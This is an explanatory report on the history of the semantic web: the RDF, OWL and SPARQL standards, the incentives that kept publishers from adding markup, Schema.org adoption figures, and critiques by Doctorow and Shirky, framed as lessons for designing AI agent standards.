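# Lessons from the Stalled Semantic Web for Forecasting AI Architectures and Standards

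## What the semantic web was meant to do

The semantic web was a plan to publish the content of the World Wide Web as structured data with defined meaning, so that software could act on that content as well as display it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989 and directed its standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), sketched an architecture for it in 1998. He, James Hendler and Ora Lassila presented the plan to general readers in 2001. Hendler was a computer scientist who also ran research on software agents at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and Lassila, of Nokia, had co-written the first specification of the plan's data format. A large community of researchers and engineers then spent two decades on the standards. Parts of the plan came into wide use, but the general web of machine-readable pages did not arrive. When software began to read the web at large, it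 relied on statistical models trained on text written for people. Designers of standards and safeguards for AI agents must similarly choose how much meaning people should write down in advance, in formal languages, and how much to leave to a model.

A program could tell a heading from a link on a web page, but it had no reliable way to tell that the page belonged to a physiotherapy clinic or that the link led to a doctor's CV. To solve this problem, *Semantic Web Road map* (Berners-Lee, 1998) proposed that people publish information in languages that machines could already process. It left teaching machines to read as a problem for artificial intelligence. Berners-Lee described the plan as "untested by anything except thought experiments".

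### Pete and Lucy

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in *Scientific American*, opens with a story about a brother and sister whose mother needs to see a specialist and then have a series of physical therapy sessions. From the doctor's office, the sister, Lucy, gives the task to her agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. The agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks up lists of providers. It keeps those that are in the mother's insurance plan, within 20 miles of her home and rated excellent or very good, and then looks for appointments that fit both siblings' calendars.

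Pete dislikes the result, a hospital across town that would mean driving back in rush hour, so he has his own agent repeat the search with stricter preferences. The second plan has a closer clinic and earlier times, but the agent warns that Pete will have to move a few less important appointments and that the insurer's list does not show the clinic under physical therapists. The agent reports that it has verified the clinic's status "by other means", and later that night Pete has it explain how.

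The article's illustration shows more of the machinery than the story does, breaking Lucy's errand into six steps. Dalhousie University's *Software Agents* page reproduces its captions. At every step, Lucy's agent follows links to definitions of the terms in her request. It agrees on a payment with a provider-finding service, which sends its own agents to insurance lists and clinic sites. Finally, Lucy's agent makes a tentative reservation.

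"The Semantic Web" describes what such an agent would find on the home page of an imaginary clinic, the Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic. The agent would learn that Dr. Hartman works on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and that the booking script takes a range of dates in a fixed format and returns free appointments. The paper argues that this would not need the sort of artificial intelligence seen in films, because the clinic's office manager would already have put the meaning into the page. The manager, who had never taken a computer science course, would do this with off-the-shelf software and resources from the Physical Therapy Association's site. Data of this kind, which a publisher adds to a page for machines to read, is called markup.

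### The clinic's page as data

The authors did not print the markup for the clinic. A minimal version, with shortened names and an invented insurance plan, could consist of four statements:

```
HartmanStrauss   isA              PhysioClinic
DrHartman        worksAt          HartmanStrauss
DrHartman        seesPatientsOn   Monday
HartmanStrauss   acceptsPlan      PlanA
```

Each line is a triple, with a subject, a predicate and an object, like a short sentence. The Resource Description Framework (RDF) is the web standard for writing data as triples. Triples that share a term connect at that term, so a set of triples forms a graph. Three of these four connect at the clinic.

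In real RDF the short names would be uniform resource identifiers (URIs), most commonly ordinary web addresses. Berners-Lee and colleagues illustrated the need for them with a business that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The clown service copies the customers' "addresses" without knowing that these are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, and so sends clowns to post offices. If a billing address and a street address each have their own URI, a program can tell them apart. Anyone may coin a URI for a new concept, so no central office has to approve the vocabulary. But W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the current draft of the standard, specifies the form of a triple and, with a few exceptions, leaves open what any given identifier refers to. A program therefore cannot determine from RDF alone what `acceptsPlan` means, or whether another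 site's `inNetwork` means the same.

That is the job of an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines classes and relations and the rules that connect them. Suppose Lucy's agent works with an insurer's terms and is looking for a `PhysicalTherapyProvider`. The clinic's page does not contain that word. But the Physical Therapy Association might publish an ontology with this line in it:

```
PhysioClinic   subClassOf   PhysicalTherapyProvider
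```

A reasoner, which is a program that works out the consequences of a set of triples, now applies a general rule: if *x* is an *A*, and *A* is a subclass of *B*, then *x* is a *B*. Put the clinic in for *x*, and a new triple follows:

```
HartmanStrauss   isA   PhysicalTherapyProvider
```

The clinic's triple and the association's together entail that statement, which nobody wrote. One graph entails another if every state of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true, so the derived triple is guaranteed to be true only if both source triples are.

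Subclasses need only RDF Schema, a small companion vocabulary to RDF. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is the standard for richer ontologies. According to Dean (2002), in *Semantic Web Languages*, it grew out of an earlier language designed mainly by members of American and European research programmes, and it adds such things as equivalence between terms. Berners-Lee had given an example of this sort of inference in a keynote of December 2000, which survives in a partial transcript, *TimBL's XML 2000 Talk*. If an email address belongs to only one person, then two records with the same address describe the same person. (If they don't, he told the conference, the two will have to share a seat.)

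The agent can now put its question. SPARQL, the query language for RDF, works by matching patterns of triples, and in simplified form the query looks like this:

```
SELECT ?clinic ?therapist WHERE {
  ?clinic      isA              PhysicalTherapyProvider .
  ?clinic      acceptsPlan      PlanA .
  ?therapist   worksAt          ?clinic .
  ?therapist   seesPatientsOn   Monday .
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks. The query engine searches for values that turn all four lines into triples in the graph, and it returns `HartmanStrauss` and `DrHartman`. Without the derived triple, the first line would match nothing, and the agent would get an empty answer even though a suitable clinic exists. Once it has the two values, the agent would send a range of dates to the clinic's booking script.

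The triples can be on different pages. The insurer could publish the one about `PlanA` on its own site, using the clinic's URI, and a program could combine the two graphs. Publishing triples this way, under URIs that a program can look up and with links to other publishers' URIs, is called linked data. Berners-Lee expected that people would then be able to search the web like a single huge database instead of like a book.

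### The layers up to proof and trust

It matters who publishes the triple about the insurance plan. A clinic's own page may be out of date, or the clinic may be lying. Berners-Lee's answer lay in the upper part of a diagram that people in the field came to call the layer cake, and that he first presented at the XML 2000 conference, according to the 2003 conference paper *Three Theses of Representation in the Semantic Web*. From the bottom up, the layers run as follows:

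| Layer | What it adds | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode and URIs | Characters for the world's main languages; names for things | One name for the clinic on every site |
| XML | A syntax for tagged documents | A file that any program can parse |
| RDF and RDF Schema | Triples, classes and subclasses | The four statements and the subclass line |
| Ontology | Equivalence, uniqueness, transitive relations | "Zip code" here means "postal code" there |
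| Logic | General if-then rules | "If the plan covers a treatment and the clinic offers it, then..." |
| Proof | A chain of reasoning that another program can check | Why the agent counts the clinic as in-plan |
| Trust | A decision about which sources to believe | The insurer's digital signature on its list |

The two lowest layers were ordinary internet technology. In an explanation of the diagram, the imaging company Agfa (2002) said the semantic web proper began at the third layer.

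The proof layer relied on proofs being easier to check than to find. Berners-Lee conceded in 1998 that no perfect algorithm existed for finding proofs, but wrote that checking a finished one was trivial. He therefore left the finding to whoever made a request, so a program asking for a protected page would send a proof of its right to see it. DAML's *Proof* (2003), a slide from DARPA's programme for semantic web languages, gives the example of Bob, who may enter W3C's site for members if he can prove that he works for a member company. Berners-Lee and colleagues never said what the "other means" were in Pete's case, but a proof might go like this. The insurer has signed a statement that `PlanA` covers every clinic the association has accredited, and the association has signed a statement that Hartman and Strauss is accredited. Therefore the plan covers the clinic, whatever the insurer's list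 shows.

Pete's software would use a reasoner to check the logic of that chain and cryptography to check the two signatures. Pete would then set rules about which keys to trust on which subjects. For example, he could accept statements about coverage signed with the insurer's key, but ignore what the insurer publishes about the quality of its clinics.

These upper layers were the least worked out. In *The upper layers*, a 2006–07 lecture at Sapienza University in Rome, Rosati told doctoral students that logic, proof and trust still had no standards. The 2003 paper criticised the whole diagram for leaving the syntactic and semantic relations between neighbouring layers unspecified, a serious gap in a design meant to combine data from people who did not know each other.

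### The standards, 1998 to 2026

The lower layers did become standards, though several years apart. The dates below come mostly from W3C's *Publication History* and from a timeline in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, 2026), drawn up for the article's 25th anniversary. The month for SPARQL comes from Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, and the month for RDF 1.1 comes from W3C's *RDF 1.1 Semantics publication history*.

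| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | Berners-Lee's road map |
| February 1999 | First RDF standard |
| December 2000 | Layer diagram |
| May 2001 | *Scientific American* article |
| February 2004 | Revised RDF; first OWL standard |
| 2006 | Principles of linked data |
| 2007 | DBpedia, a large body of triples extracted from Wikipedia |
| January 2008 | SPARQL |
| 2009 | OWL 2, a more expressive version |
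| 2011 | Schema.org, the large search engines' shared vocabulary for markup |
| 2012 | Wikidata, an open knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) |
| February 2014 | RDF 1.1 |
| 2024 | Standard method for comparing and signing RDF graphs |
| April 2026 | RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation |

An agent in 2001 could not have run the query above because SPARQL was still almost seven years away. The article called digital signatures a vital feature, but the standard method for signing RDF graphs came 23 years later.

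A Candidate Recommendation is a specification for which W3C is still gathering experience from implementers. The main new feature of RDF 1.2 is that a triple can be the object of another triple. A database can thus record that the clinic claims to accept `PlanA` without asserting that the clinic does. The basic model in the 1998 road map already included statements about statements. The group now giving them a more concise form has a mandate until April 2027 under W3C's *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* (2025), and Ora Lassila is one of its two chairs.

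### What the designers predicted

In 1998 Berners-Lee predicted a web in which machine reasoning would be "ubiquitous and devastatingly powerful". The 2001 article was more specific. Ordinary organisations would annotate their own pages, and at a small clinic the office manager would do it. Agents would roam from page to page on the open web, find services through directories like the Yellow Pages, and exchange data with agents they had not been designed to work with. The users would be people running errands, like Pete and Lucy. Berners-Lee and colleagues set no date, but they expected significant new functionality "in the near future" and thought agents would become exponentially more useful as machine-readable content accumulated.

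They accepted that data on an open web would be inconsistent, just as the web's design tolerated broken links, and that the more complicated jobs would need some artificial intelligence. Berners-Lee guessed in the road map that many everyday problems would take only a few steps of inference, "say two", out on the open web. The query about the clinic took one. The plan did, however, need many parties to publish data. Lucy's errand draws on data from a doctor, a directory of providers, an insurer, a rating service and every clinic in the area, all independent of one another.

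In this report, "stalled" means that a standard survives in some domains but never reached the general use its designers predicted. A hospital group that keeps its own records in RDF is evidence of survival. The 2001 article predicted much wider use, with strangers' agents doing household errands across pages that ordinary publishers had annotated. W3C's *Semantic Web Standards* page sets a lower bar. It describes a "Web of data" that lets computers do more useful work and supports trusted interactions, and it doesn't mention personal agents. The project looks more successful by that description. There is little dispute that it has not met the higher bar, since two of the three original authors, writing with Hogan in 2026, concede that the web of Pete and Lucy is still out of reach.

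Today's agents are instead built around a language model, a statistical model that learns to interpret and produce text by being trained to predict it. A surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a list of possible actions, such as opening a page or filling in a form. The model picks one, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Such an agent can find Dr. Hartman's working days in an ordinary English sentence on the clinic's page, without any triples.

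## Why publishers marked up so little of their content

In 2001 no software could read the clinic's page that well, so the plan depended on the office manager to mark it up. The manager would have had to spend working hours on markup that patients never see, for agents that did not yet exist. If the agents had come, much of the benefit would have gone to patients, who would have made fewer phone calls, and to whoever sold the agents.

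### What the publisher pays and gets

A publisher that looks only at its own accounts will add markup if

```
p × G  >  C + R
```

On the left, p is the chance that some software uses the markup in a way that benefits the publisher, and G is the size of that benefit. On the right, C is the cost of writing the markup and keeping it correct, and R is the expected loss from visitors who stay away because software has already given them the information they wanted. Neither side includes the time that Lucy saves.

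In 2001, marking up content was expensive and could lose publishers visitors. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, name the high cost of annotation and the difficulty of agreeing on ontologies as the two things that held back adoption. Aidan Hogan, in *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On*, points out that advertising revenue is one of the main incentives for publishing on the web, and that it is unclear how this would work if the visitor is a program.

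The bigger problem was p, because it depended on what everyone else did. Lucy's errand needs data from at least five parties. If each of five independently has a 50% chance of publishing usable markup, all five do so in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵). Even at 90% each, the errand fails about 40% of the time. So the clinic's markup brings the clinic little benefit until the others have published theirs, and each of them is in the same position.

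Hogan describes the lack of markup as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which publishers wait for applications and developers wait for data. Advocates of linked data tried to solve it by persuading organisations to publish first, on the implicit promise that applications would follow. By his account, the applications did not emerge, and many of the datasets and services went offline. Petrova and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck was the agents, which could not reason well enough to support applications that anyone would publish data for. That would also have kept the amount of markup low. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody could test capable agents on a well-annotated web.

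Some invented annual figures for the clinic show how the terms interact. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of bringing the clinic $1,000 worth of new patients. Then suppose a search engine starts to display marked-up pages more attractively and, separately, somebody writes a plug-in that generates the markup from what the clinic has already typed into its website software.

| Situation | p × G | C + R | Worth it to the clinic? |
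|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, markup by hand | 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 | $500 + $10 = $510 | No |
| Search reward, markup by hand | 0.5 × $600 = $300 | $500 + $50 = $550 | No |
| No reward, plug-in | 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 | $50 + $10 = $60 | No |
| Search reward and plug-in | 0.5 × $600 = $300 | $50 + $50 = $100 | Yes |

The gain is smaller with the search engine, because a better-looking result brings a few extra clicks rather than a booked patient. The clinic also loses more from missed website visits, because some people now get the phone number from the results page. But p is 25 times higher, because an improved search result requires only one page and one search engine, and no insurer has to publish anything. On these figures, the clinic needs both the reward and the plug-in. A large shop, which has far more to gain from each extra click, might well do the work by hand.

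### Doctorow's seven obstacles

In *Metacrap*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2001) gave seven reasons why people would never describe their own material reliably. He finished the first draft on 15 May 2001, the month of the *Scientific American* article, but he was criticizing all explicit metadata (data about data, such as titles and keywords), not only the semantic web. His running example was a group of washing machine makers who agree on a common vocabulary so that shoppers' software can compare their products. He called all seven obstacles insurmountable, but some of his arguments have held up better than others.

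The first problem was that people lie, as HTML's keywords tag had already shown. The tag lets authors list a page's topics where readers won't see them. By mid-1997 four of the seven major search engines used it, and authors stuffed it with repeated or misleading words. The web magazine Ariadne examined the site of the Heaven's Gate religious group, which repeated each of its keywords several times and hid a huge number more as black text on a black background. People who searched for "millennium" or "extraterrestrial" would probably have found the site near the top of their results. Lycos dropped the tag in 1998, and Google never supported it. AltaVista gave up on it too, and its director of internet search, Jon Glick, blamed repetition and spam. Doctorow complained that an AltaVista search for any common term often put a porn link in the first ten results. *Search engines don't care!* (Willison,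 2002) reported in November that Inktomi was the only major engine still reading the tag, and that it gave the tag very low priority.

The inequality explains why spammers were so quick to put false information in the tag. For a spammer, C was a minute of typing and G was a stream of visitors who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Once search engines began ignoring the tag in response, p fell to zero for honest authors too.

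Doctorow's next two obstacles were that people are lazy and that people are stupid. He predicted that at least one of ten random music files from Napster would lack a title or an artist, although the user could have fetched them with one click. And eBay had nine listings for "Plam Pilots", a misspelling that was losing the sellers bids. He was right about how people behave. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, a December 2015 history by engineers at Google and Microsoft, recall that site owners often got the format of early markup wrong. Software that read it therefore needed complex parsers, which turned out to be as brittle as the programs that had scraped data from ordinary pages. But Doctorow also wrote that no amount of ease of use would end the laziness, and he didn't allow for tools that require no effort from the user. Guha and colleagues call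 extensions for WordPress and Drupal, two widely used systems for running websites, a key driver of adoption.

His fourth obstacle was that people are poor observers of themselves. When the ratings company Nielsen asked families to log their viewing, they reported watching a lot of *Masterpiece Theater*, but set-top boxes later recorded other programs. There is little evidence on how much this harmed markup. It probably mattered least of the seven, because a price or a publication date is already in the site's database and providing it requires no self-knowledge.

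Two more obstacles concerned agreement: schemas are not neutral, and there is more than one way to describe something. A maker of small, environmentally friendly washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a maker of flashy ones would put colour first. For simple labels this proved less serious than Doctorow expected, mainly because the search engines supplied a vocabulary and publishers adopted it without having to negotiate. Where two trades disagreed, as librarians and shops do about what counts as a copy of a product, the vocabulary kept both ways of describing it. Detailed definitions, like those in biomedical ontologies, are much harder to agree on.

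The remaining obstacle, that metrics influence results, arose almost exactly as predicted. In 2019 Schema.org added a type for frequently asked questions (FAQ) pages to its vocabulary, and Google displayed the marked-up questions and answers in its search results. Joost de Valk's *FAQ schema died twice. The fix is FAQSection* (2026) recounts how site owners then added fake FAQs to the bottom of product pages, service pages and essays. De Valk had helped build the markup feature of Yoast SEO, a plug-in that runs on millions of WordPress sites, and he admits that many of their owners added the markup in two clicks without asking whether it was accurate.

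Google had learned from the keywords tag. Its instructions to publishers, *FAQ (FAQPage, Question, Answer) structured data*, required every marked-up question and answer to be visible to human readers and banned using the markup for advertising. If Google penalized a page for breaking the rules, it would ignore the page's structured data. The visibility requirement rules out black text on a black background, but publishers can still add visible questions that nobody asks. Enforcement also requires the staff and market power to police millions of sites, which Pete's agent would not have had.

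Doctorow still wanted to use metadata, but he preferred the kind that people produce without meaning to. His example was Google's practice of counting the links to a page.

### How search engines made markup pay

Schema.org is the main counterexample to this pessimism. Several earlier formats had succeeded in narrow fields, and Guha and colleagues observe that each supplied data to one class of popular application. RSS, for instance, fed headlines to personalised home pages. A general web of data needed an equally popular application that covered every subject, and text search turned out to be that application.

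Yahoo, and then Google, began to add details from a page's markup to the short description under a search result. They did this for about ten subjects, such as recipes and events, and a few hundred thousand sites added markup. But each subject had its own vocabulary, and the search engines recommended different ones. Most site owners found this confusing and added nothing. In June 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo therefore launched Schema.org, a single vocabulary with 297 classes and 187 relations. Site owners could now mark up a page once for several large search engines. The companies made most decisions privately in the first year, and the Russian search engine Yandex joined later.

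The designers also moved costs from publishers to readers, on the principle that complexity belongs with whichever side has fewer members. Linked data asks for a URI for every person, place and product. Schema.org insists on URIs only for its own terms, and leaves it to the search engine to work out whether two pages mean the same Dr. Hartman. The clinic's markup might look like this in JSON-LD, a notation that goes into a block of code on the page:

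```
{
  "@context": "https://schema.org",
  "@type": "MedicalClinic",
  "name": "Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic",
  "telephone": "555-0100",
  "openingHours": "Mo-Fr 08:00-17:00"
}
```

A plug-in can fill in all of that from a contact form, but none of it covers insurance plans or the days Dr. Hartman sees patients.

*A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary* (Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim, 2015) gives better display in search results as publishers' main motive. The study counted the classes that publishers used in public crawls of the web, but did not survey the publishers themselves. Google was promoting seven classes at the time. Between the 2013 and 2014 crawls, the number of sites using the class for products rose from 56,537 to 89,683, and the number using the class for articles rose from 65,864 to 88,569. But 113 of the 233 classes that Schema.org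 had added in an early round of releases appeared on no site in the crawls. Many of these were medical terms such as `Nerve` and `Vein`. Others described actions and were mostly meant for emails, which the crawls did not cover.

The growth rates of the seven classes Google promoted fit this explanation less well. All seven grew more slowly than Schema.org as a whole, which went from 399,139 sites to 731,573. These rates are weak evidence, because the promoted classes had a head start and the two crawls covered different sites. But markup also spread where Google was not promoting it. In 2014, the property that lists a blog's posts appeared on 33,946 sites, more than the number using any one of five of the promoted classes, possibly because systems such as Drupal had begun to add Schema.org markup automatically.

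### How much of the web has markup

In an October 2013 keynote, Guha said 15% of crawled pages had Schema.org markup. Two years later, Guha and colleagues found it on 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion pages, up from 22% the year before, and estimated that at least 12 million sites used it. They ran Schema.org and drew partly on Google's private index, so outsiders could not repeat the count.

Others have since measured markup themselves. Web Data Commons extracts structured data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Brinkmann (2024) and Brinkmann (2025) announced its results for two successive autumns. The HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, reported on markup in its *Web Almanac* (2022) and again in the search chapter of a later edition (HTTP Archive, 2025). W3Techs (2026) surveys the technologies that websites use.

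| Date | Measured by | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Guha and colleagues | Pages with Schema.org markup | 22% |
| 2015 | Guha and colleagues | Pages with Schema.org markup | 31.3% |
| 2021 | HTTP Archive | Mobile pages with structured data | 42.5% |
| 2022 | HTTP Archive | Mobile pages with structured data | 45.1% |
| Autumn 2023 | Brinkmann | Pages with any of four formats | 50.6% |
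| October 2024 | Brinkmann | Pages with any of four formats | 51.3% |
| 2025 | HTTP Archive | Pages with structured data | 50% |
| February 2026 | W3Techs | Websites with JSON-LD | 52.9% |

These rows use different samples and definitions, so they don't show a single trend, but the independent counts agree that about half of all pages now have some markup. In the October 2024 crawl, 44% of sites had it (16.5 million of 37.4 million). Growth has slowed a good deal. The share in Common Crawl rose by less than one percentage point in a year, as did the share of websites with JSON-LD, which had been 52.2% in W3Techs' *Distribution of structured data formats among websites that use HTML* (2025).

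### What happened when Google withdrew the rewards

Publishers who add markup to get special displays in search results might be expected to drop it when those displays end. Google has ended several, so this can be checked. HTTP Archive's *Structured data* (2024) records that Google withdrew the displays for FAQs and how-to instructions in 2023, and scheduled the end of the "sitelinks search box", which let people search a site from Google's results, for November 2024. The 2023 change exempted FAQs on well-known government and health sites, but Google ended those displays too on 7 May 2026.

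The best data on the response come from the monthly usage figures that Schema.org began to publish in June 2026, based on Google's crawl (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). The first release covers May. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) reported the FAQ type on between 1 and 10 million domains and the how-to type on between 100,000 and 1 million. The type behind the search box was on more than 10 million domains, and was still among the twelve most common types on the web a year and a half after Google had retired the feature.

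This is a poor experiment because there is no matching count from before 2023, and the ranges are so wide that they would not show a fall from nine million domains to two million. For FAQs, the May figures can reflect only the partial withdrawal of 2023, because the final withdrawal came that same month. The figures still rule out a mass removal of search-box markup and make a mass removal of FAQ markup unlikely.

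This persistence is consistent with the inequality. Once a plug-in writes the markup, C is close to zero, so even the $20 from the table's first row exceeds the $10 of lost visitors, and removing the markup would take the clinic some effort. Google told publishers in 2023 that they didn't need to remove it, and according to De Valk, Bing still uses FAQ markup. A count of marked-up sites in 2026 therefore partly reflects old rewards and plug-in defaults, and overstates how many publishers would choose to add the markup today. De Valk also sees the cycle starting again, with many articles telling publishers that AI search favours FAQ markup. He found no primary source from the AI companies for this claim.

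### Which facts publishers mark up

The May 2026 figures also show what the markup describes. Of the 958 types in the dataset, PPC Land counted 12 on more than 10 million domains and 485 on fewer than 1,000. Properties are even more lopsided, with 3,779 of 4,587 on fewer than 1,000 domains. The top 12 types include `Organization` and `Person`, but several describe the layout of a website, such as `WebPage`, `ListItem` and `BreadcrumbList` (the trail of links that shows where a page sits within a site). Types for the header, footer and sidebar of a WordPress page each appear on more than a million domains, and probably few people typed those in by hand. The next group, on between 1 and 10 million domains, includes products, offers, reviews, local businesses and articles. The common properties are similar: names, images, authors and dates, then prices, ratings and addresses.

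Publishers rarely mark up facts that few of the large services that read markup display. `ClaimReview`, which fact-checkers use to label their verdicts, appears on 1,000 to 10,000 domains, and the type for a correction to an article appears on fewer than 1,000. `MedicalClinic`, `Physician` and the property for whether a doctor accepts new patients each appear on 10,000 to 100,000 domains. Most of the detailed medical properties appear on fewer than 1,000.

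According to *About Usage Statistics*, the dataset's documentation, medical terms will always rank low because there are relatively few medical websites. This explains the low count of clinics, but not the gap between the types and their properties. If at least 10,000 domains use a medical type and fewer than 1,000 use a given property, fewer than one in ten of the sites that declare the type can be including that property. The counting method also makes sparse markup look more extensive than it is, since a domain counts as using a term even if the term appears on only one page.

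Guha and colleagues had found similarly sparse markup in 2015. The average marked-up page contained 26 statements about six entities, or roughly four each. Schema.org has a property for linking an entity to a well-known page about it, which would have served some of the same purposes as URIs in linked data, but few publishers used it.

Open Graph, the most widespread format, carries even less information. Facebook introduced it in 2010 as a handful of tags that control the title, picture and description in the preview when somebody shares a link. W3Techs found it on 70.1% of websites in February 2026, well ahead of JSON-LD, and found the equivalent tags for Twitter on 55.7%. Only 21.6% of sites had no structured data.

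A few large companies read this markup. Besides the search engines, Guha and colleagues list Apple and Pinterest, among others, and Google's Gmail, which turns marked-up booking confirmations into reminders. Publishers supply the labels that these companies display. In 2026, Lucy's agent could collect the name, address and perhaps the opening hours from a typical clinic's page as structured data, but it would have to find out about the insurance plan some other way.

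## Why shared vocabularies and automated reasoning did not scale to the open web

If every clinic, insurer and rating service near Lucy's mother had found markup worth the money, Lucy's agent would hold thousands of triples from organisations that had never coordinated with one another. Before booking anything, it would have to work out which terms meant the same thing and then draw reliable conclusions from the combined triples. Software can do both when one team maintains the data, but on the open web each new publisher may add another vocabulary to reconcile and another set of mistakes.

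### Two meanings of "appointment"

Imagine that Hartman and Strauss uses `Appointment` for a slot that a patient has booked. Another clinic, Riverside, uses the same word for any slot in its calendar, booked or free. The two terms have different URIs, so no program will confuse them by accident. But an agent that wants to compare the clinics needs somebody to map one vocabulary to the other. A mapper in a hurry might use OWL to declare the two classes equivalent:

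```
hs:Appointment   equivalentClass   rs:Appointment
```

The prefixes stand for the two clinics' web addresses. Equivalence runs in both directions, so a reasoner would conclude that patients have booked every slot in Riverside's calendar, and Lucy's agent would pass over Riverside as full. The correct statement is weaker:

```
hs:Appointment   subClassOf   rs:Appointment
```

This only establishes that a booked slot is a slot. To find free slots at Riverside, the agent needs another rule about the field where Riverside records bookings, and only someone who understands both systems can write that rule. A software update at either clinic can break it.

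The number of mappings also grows quickly. If twenty clinics each have their own vocabulary, mapping every pair directly takes 190 mappings (20 × 19 / 2). Mapping them all to one shared vocabulary takes only 20, which is why the 2001 plan relied on bodies like the Physical Therapy Association. But the association then has to decide what an appointment is, and some of its members will have to change their records or accept a definition that fits them poorly. Hogan describes the critics' view that such conflicts are the real reason systems fail to work together. On that view, an ontology doesn't settle the conflicts, because people must settle them before they can write it.

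### Shirky's essay and the replies

Clay Shirky, a writer on the social and economic effects of the internet, used this difficulty to argue against the whole project. *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* (Shirky, 2003) defines the semantic web as "a machine for creating syllogisms". For example, given that Clay Shirky created shirky.com and that the creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn, the machine could infer that Clay Shirky lives in Brooklyn. Shirky argued that such a machine would be of little use because people use syllogisms in almost no part of their lives.

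Shirky argued that people mostly reason from partial information, by guesswork and habit, and that their statements are seldom true in the strict way a syllogism requires. Given that he lives in Brooklyn and that people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent, a reasoner would wrongly conclude that he pronounces his own site "shoiky.com". The statement about accents has the same form as "People who live in France speak French", which most listeners would accept, so software cannot tell from the form which generalisations are safe to build on. Checking each one against a library of background statements would not help, because those statements would need background of their own. The clinic's markup has the same weakness, since "Dr. Hartman sees patients on Monday" is false on public holidays.

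Some of Shirky's other examples are weaker. In one, he started from the statements that US citizens are people, that the First Amendment covers the rights of US citizens, and that it protects Nike. He derived that Nike is a person, and that linking to a medical database would then imply that Nike has kidneys. An OWL reasoner would not conclude that Nike is a person, because nothing in the statements limits the First Amendment's protection to people.

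The other half of the essay was about agreement. Shirky argued that every classification expresses a worldview. The Soviet library catalogue put the classics of Marxism-Leninism first, and Melvil Dewey's grouped all non-Christian religions at the end of its religion section, so nobody can map one neatly onto the other. A small group can agree on a lot, but he saw no way for a large group to agree on more than a little. He expected useful metadata to come from people who designed it a bit at a time, for their own purposes. Bloggers had done this when they adopted a standard way for a page to point to its news feed within days of the first suggestion.

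Researchers replied to the essay within weeks. Hawke (2003), of W3C, had written the explanation of how to buy a book over the semantic web that the essay mocks. He complained of straw men but conceded that it was hard to devise an ontology that works for lots of people, and asked whether there was any other way to make systems interoperate. Brickley (2003), also at W3C, was puzzled by the idea that anyone wanted a single global ontology. He wrote that RDF let vocabularies compete, and that developers were already combining vocabularies whose creators barely knew each other, covering documents, calendars, music and personal profiles. Many of these applications needed no inference rules. In a mailing-list message the same week, quoted by Newman (2003), he called the rules "the icing on the cake" and data on the web the goal.

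Brickley's account of RDF was accurate, but it doesn't help with the two clinics. One graph can hold both of their vocabularies without a syntax error, but the agent still has no way to relate `hs:Appointment` to `rs:Appointment`. In defending RDF, he also gave up much of the 2001 plan. An agent that finds data in familiar vocabularies and ignores the rest is useful, but it could not have done Lucy's errand, which required interpreting unfamiliar vocabularies and making at least one inference.

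The most balanced reply came from McDermott (2003), a Yale computer scientist and critic of deduction whom Shirky had praised. He partly agreed with the essay. He thought Shirky underrated deductive rules for jobs such as converting one type of data into another, but that many semantic web researchers were too optimistic about using deduction for harder subjects such as contractual obligations. He cared more about computation in general than about deduction. Tax software, for example, works out what a person owes without producing a proof, and producing one would be rather difficult.

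Shirky was wrong that biologists could not have a universal standard for describing genes while they still disagreed about what a gene is. The Gene Ontology, which biologists published in 2000, three years before his essay, is now one of the most established vocabularies in science. It has standard terms for what gene products do and where in the cell they do it, and biologists could agree on those without settling what a gene is. His claim that larger groups agree in less depth has held up better. Schema.org got millions of sites to agree on simple labels such as `telephone`, while the more detailed agreements are among specialists.

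### When two names refer to one person

Even publishers who share a vocabulary may use different URIs for the same person. Shirky quoted a 2001 tutorial's claim that merging two databases only required recording that "Person Name" in one meant the same as "Name" in the other. He replied that this was the trivial part, and that the hard part was deciding whether one database's John Smith was the other's John Q. Smith.

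OWL has a relation for recording the decision once somebody has made it:

```
clinic:DrHartman   sameAs   insurer:JHartman
```

A reasoner infers from this that whatever is true of either is true of both. If the insurer's J. Hartman is the doctor's daughter, a surgeon in the next town, the reasoner assigns her specialty, ratings and surgery's address to Dr. Hartman, and his Monday patients to her. It also follows chains of links. Suppose ten URIs on various sites correctly refer to the father and fifteen to the daughter. One wrong link between the two groups merges all 25 records into one person and creates 150 false pairs (10 × 15).

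Berners-Lee's example from 2000, a rule that two records with the same email address must describe the same person, can fail in the same way. The rule works for personal addresses, but if Dr. Hartman and his receptionist both list the clinic's general address, a reasoner will treat them as one person.

The relation cannot express that two things are probably the same, or only closely related. A publisher who uses it to connect a clinic that accepts `PlanA` to the building it occupies has asserted that the building accepts `PlanA` too. Durusau (2025), a long-standing editor of document standards, proposes in *I Know Why The Semantic Web Failed* that systems should treat identity as a matter of degree and record how uncertain each match is. Durusau also thinks the plan asked too much of people by inviting them to create new identifiers, at their own expense, for things that already had good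 names.

### How one contradiction spreads

The four triples about the clinic in 2001 could not have contradicted each other, because plain triples and subclasses offer almost no way to state that something is false. OWL provides a way by letting an ontology declare two classes disjoint, which means that nothing belongs to both. This helps catch mistakes but also makes the data more fragile.

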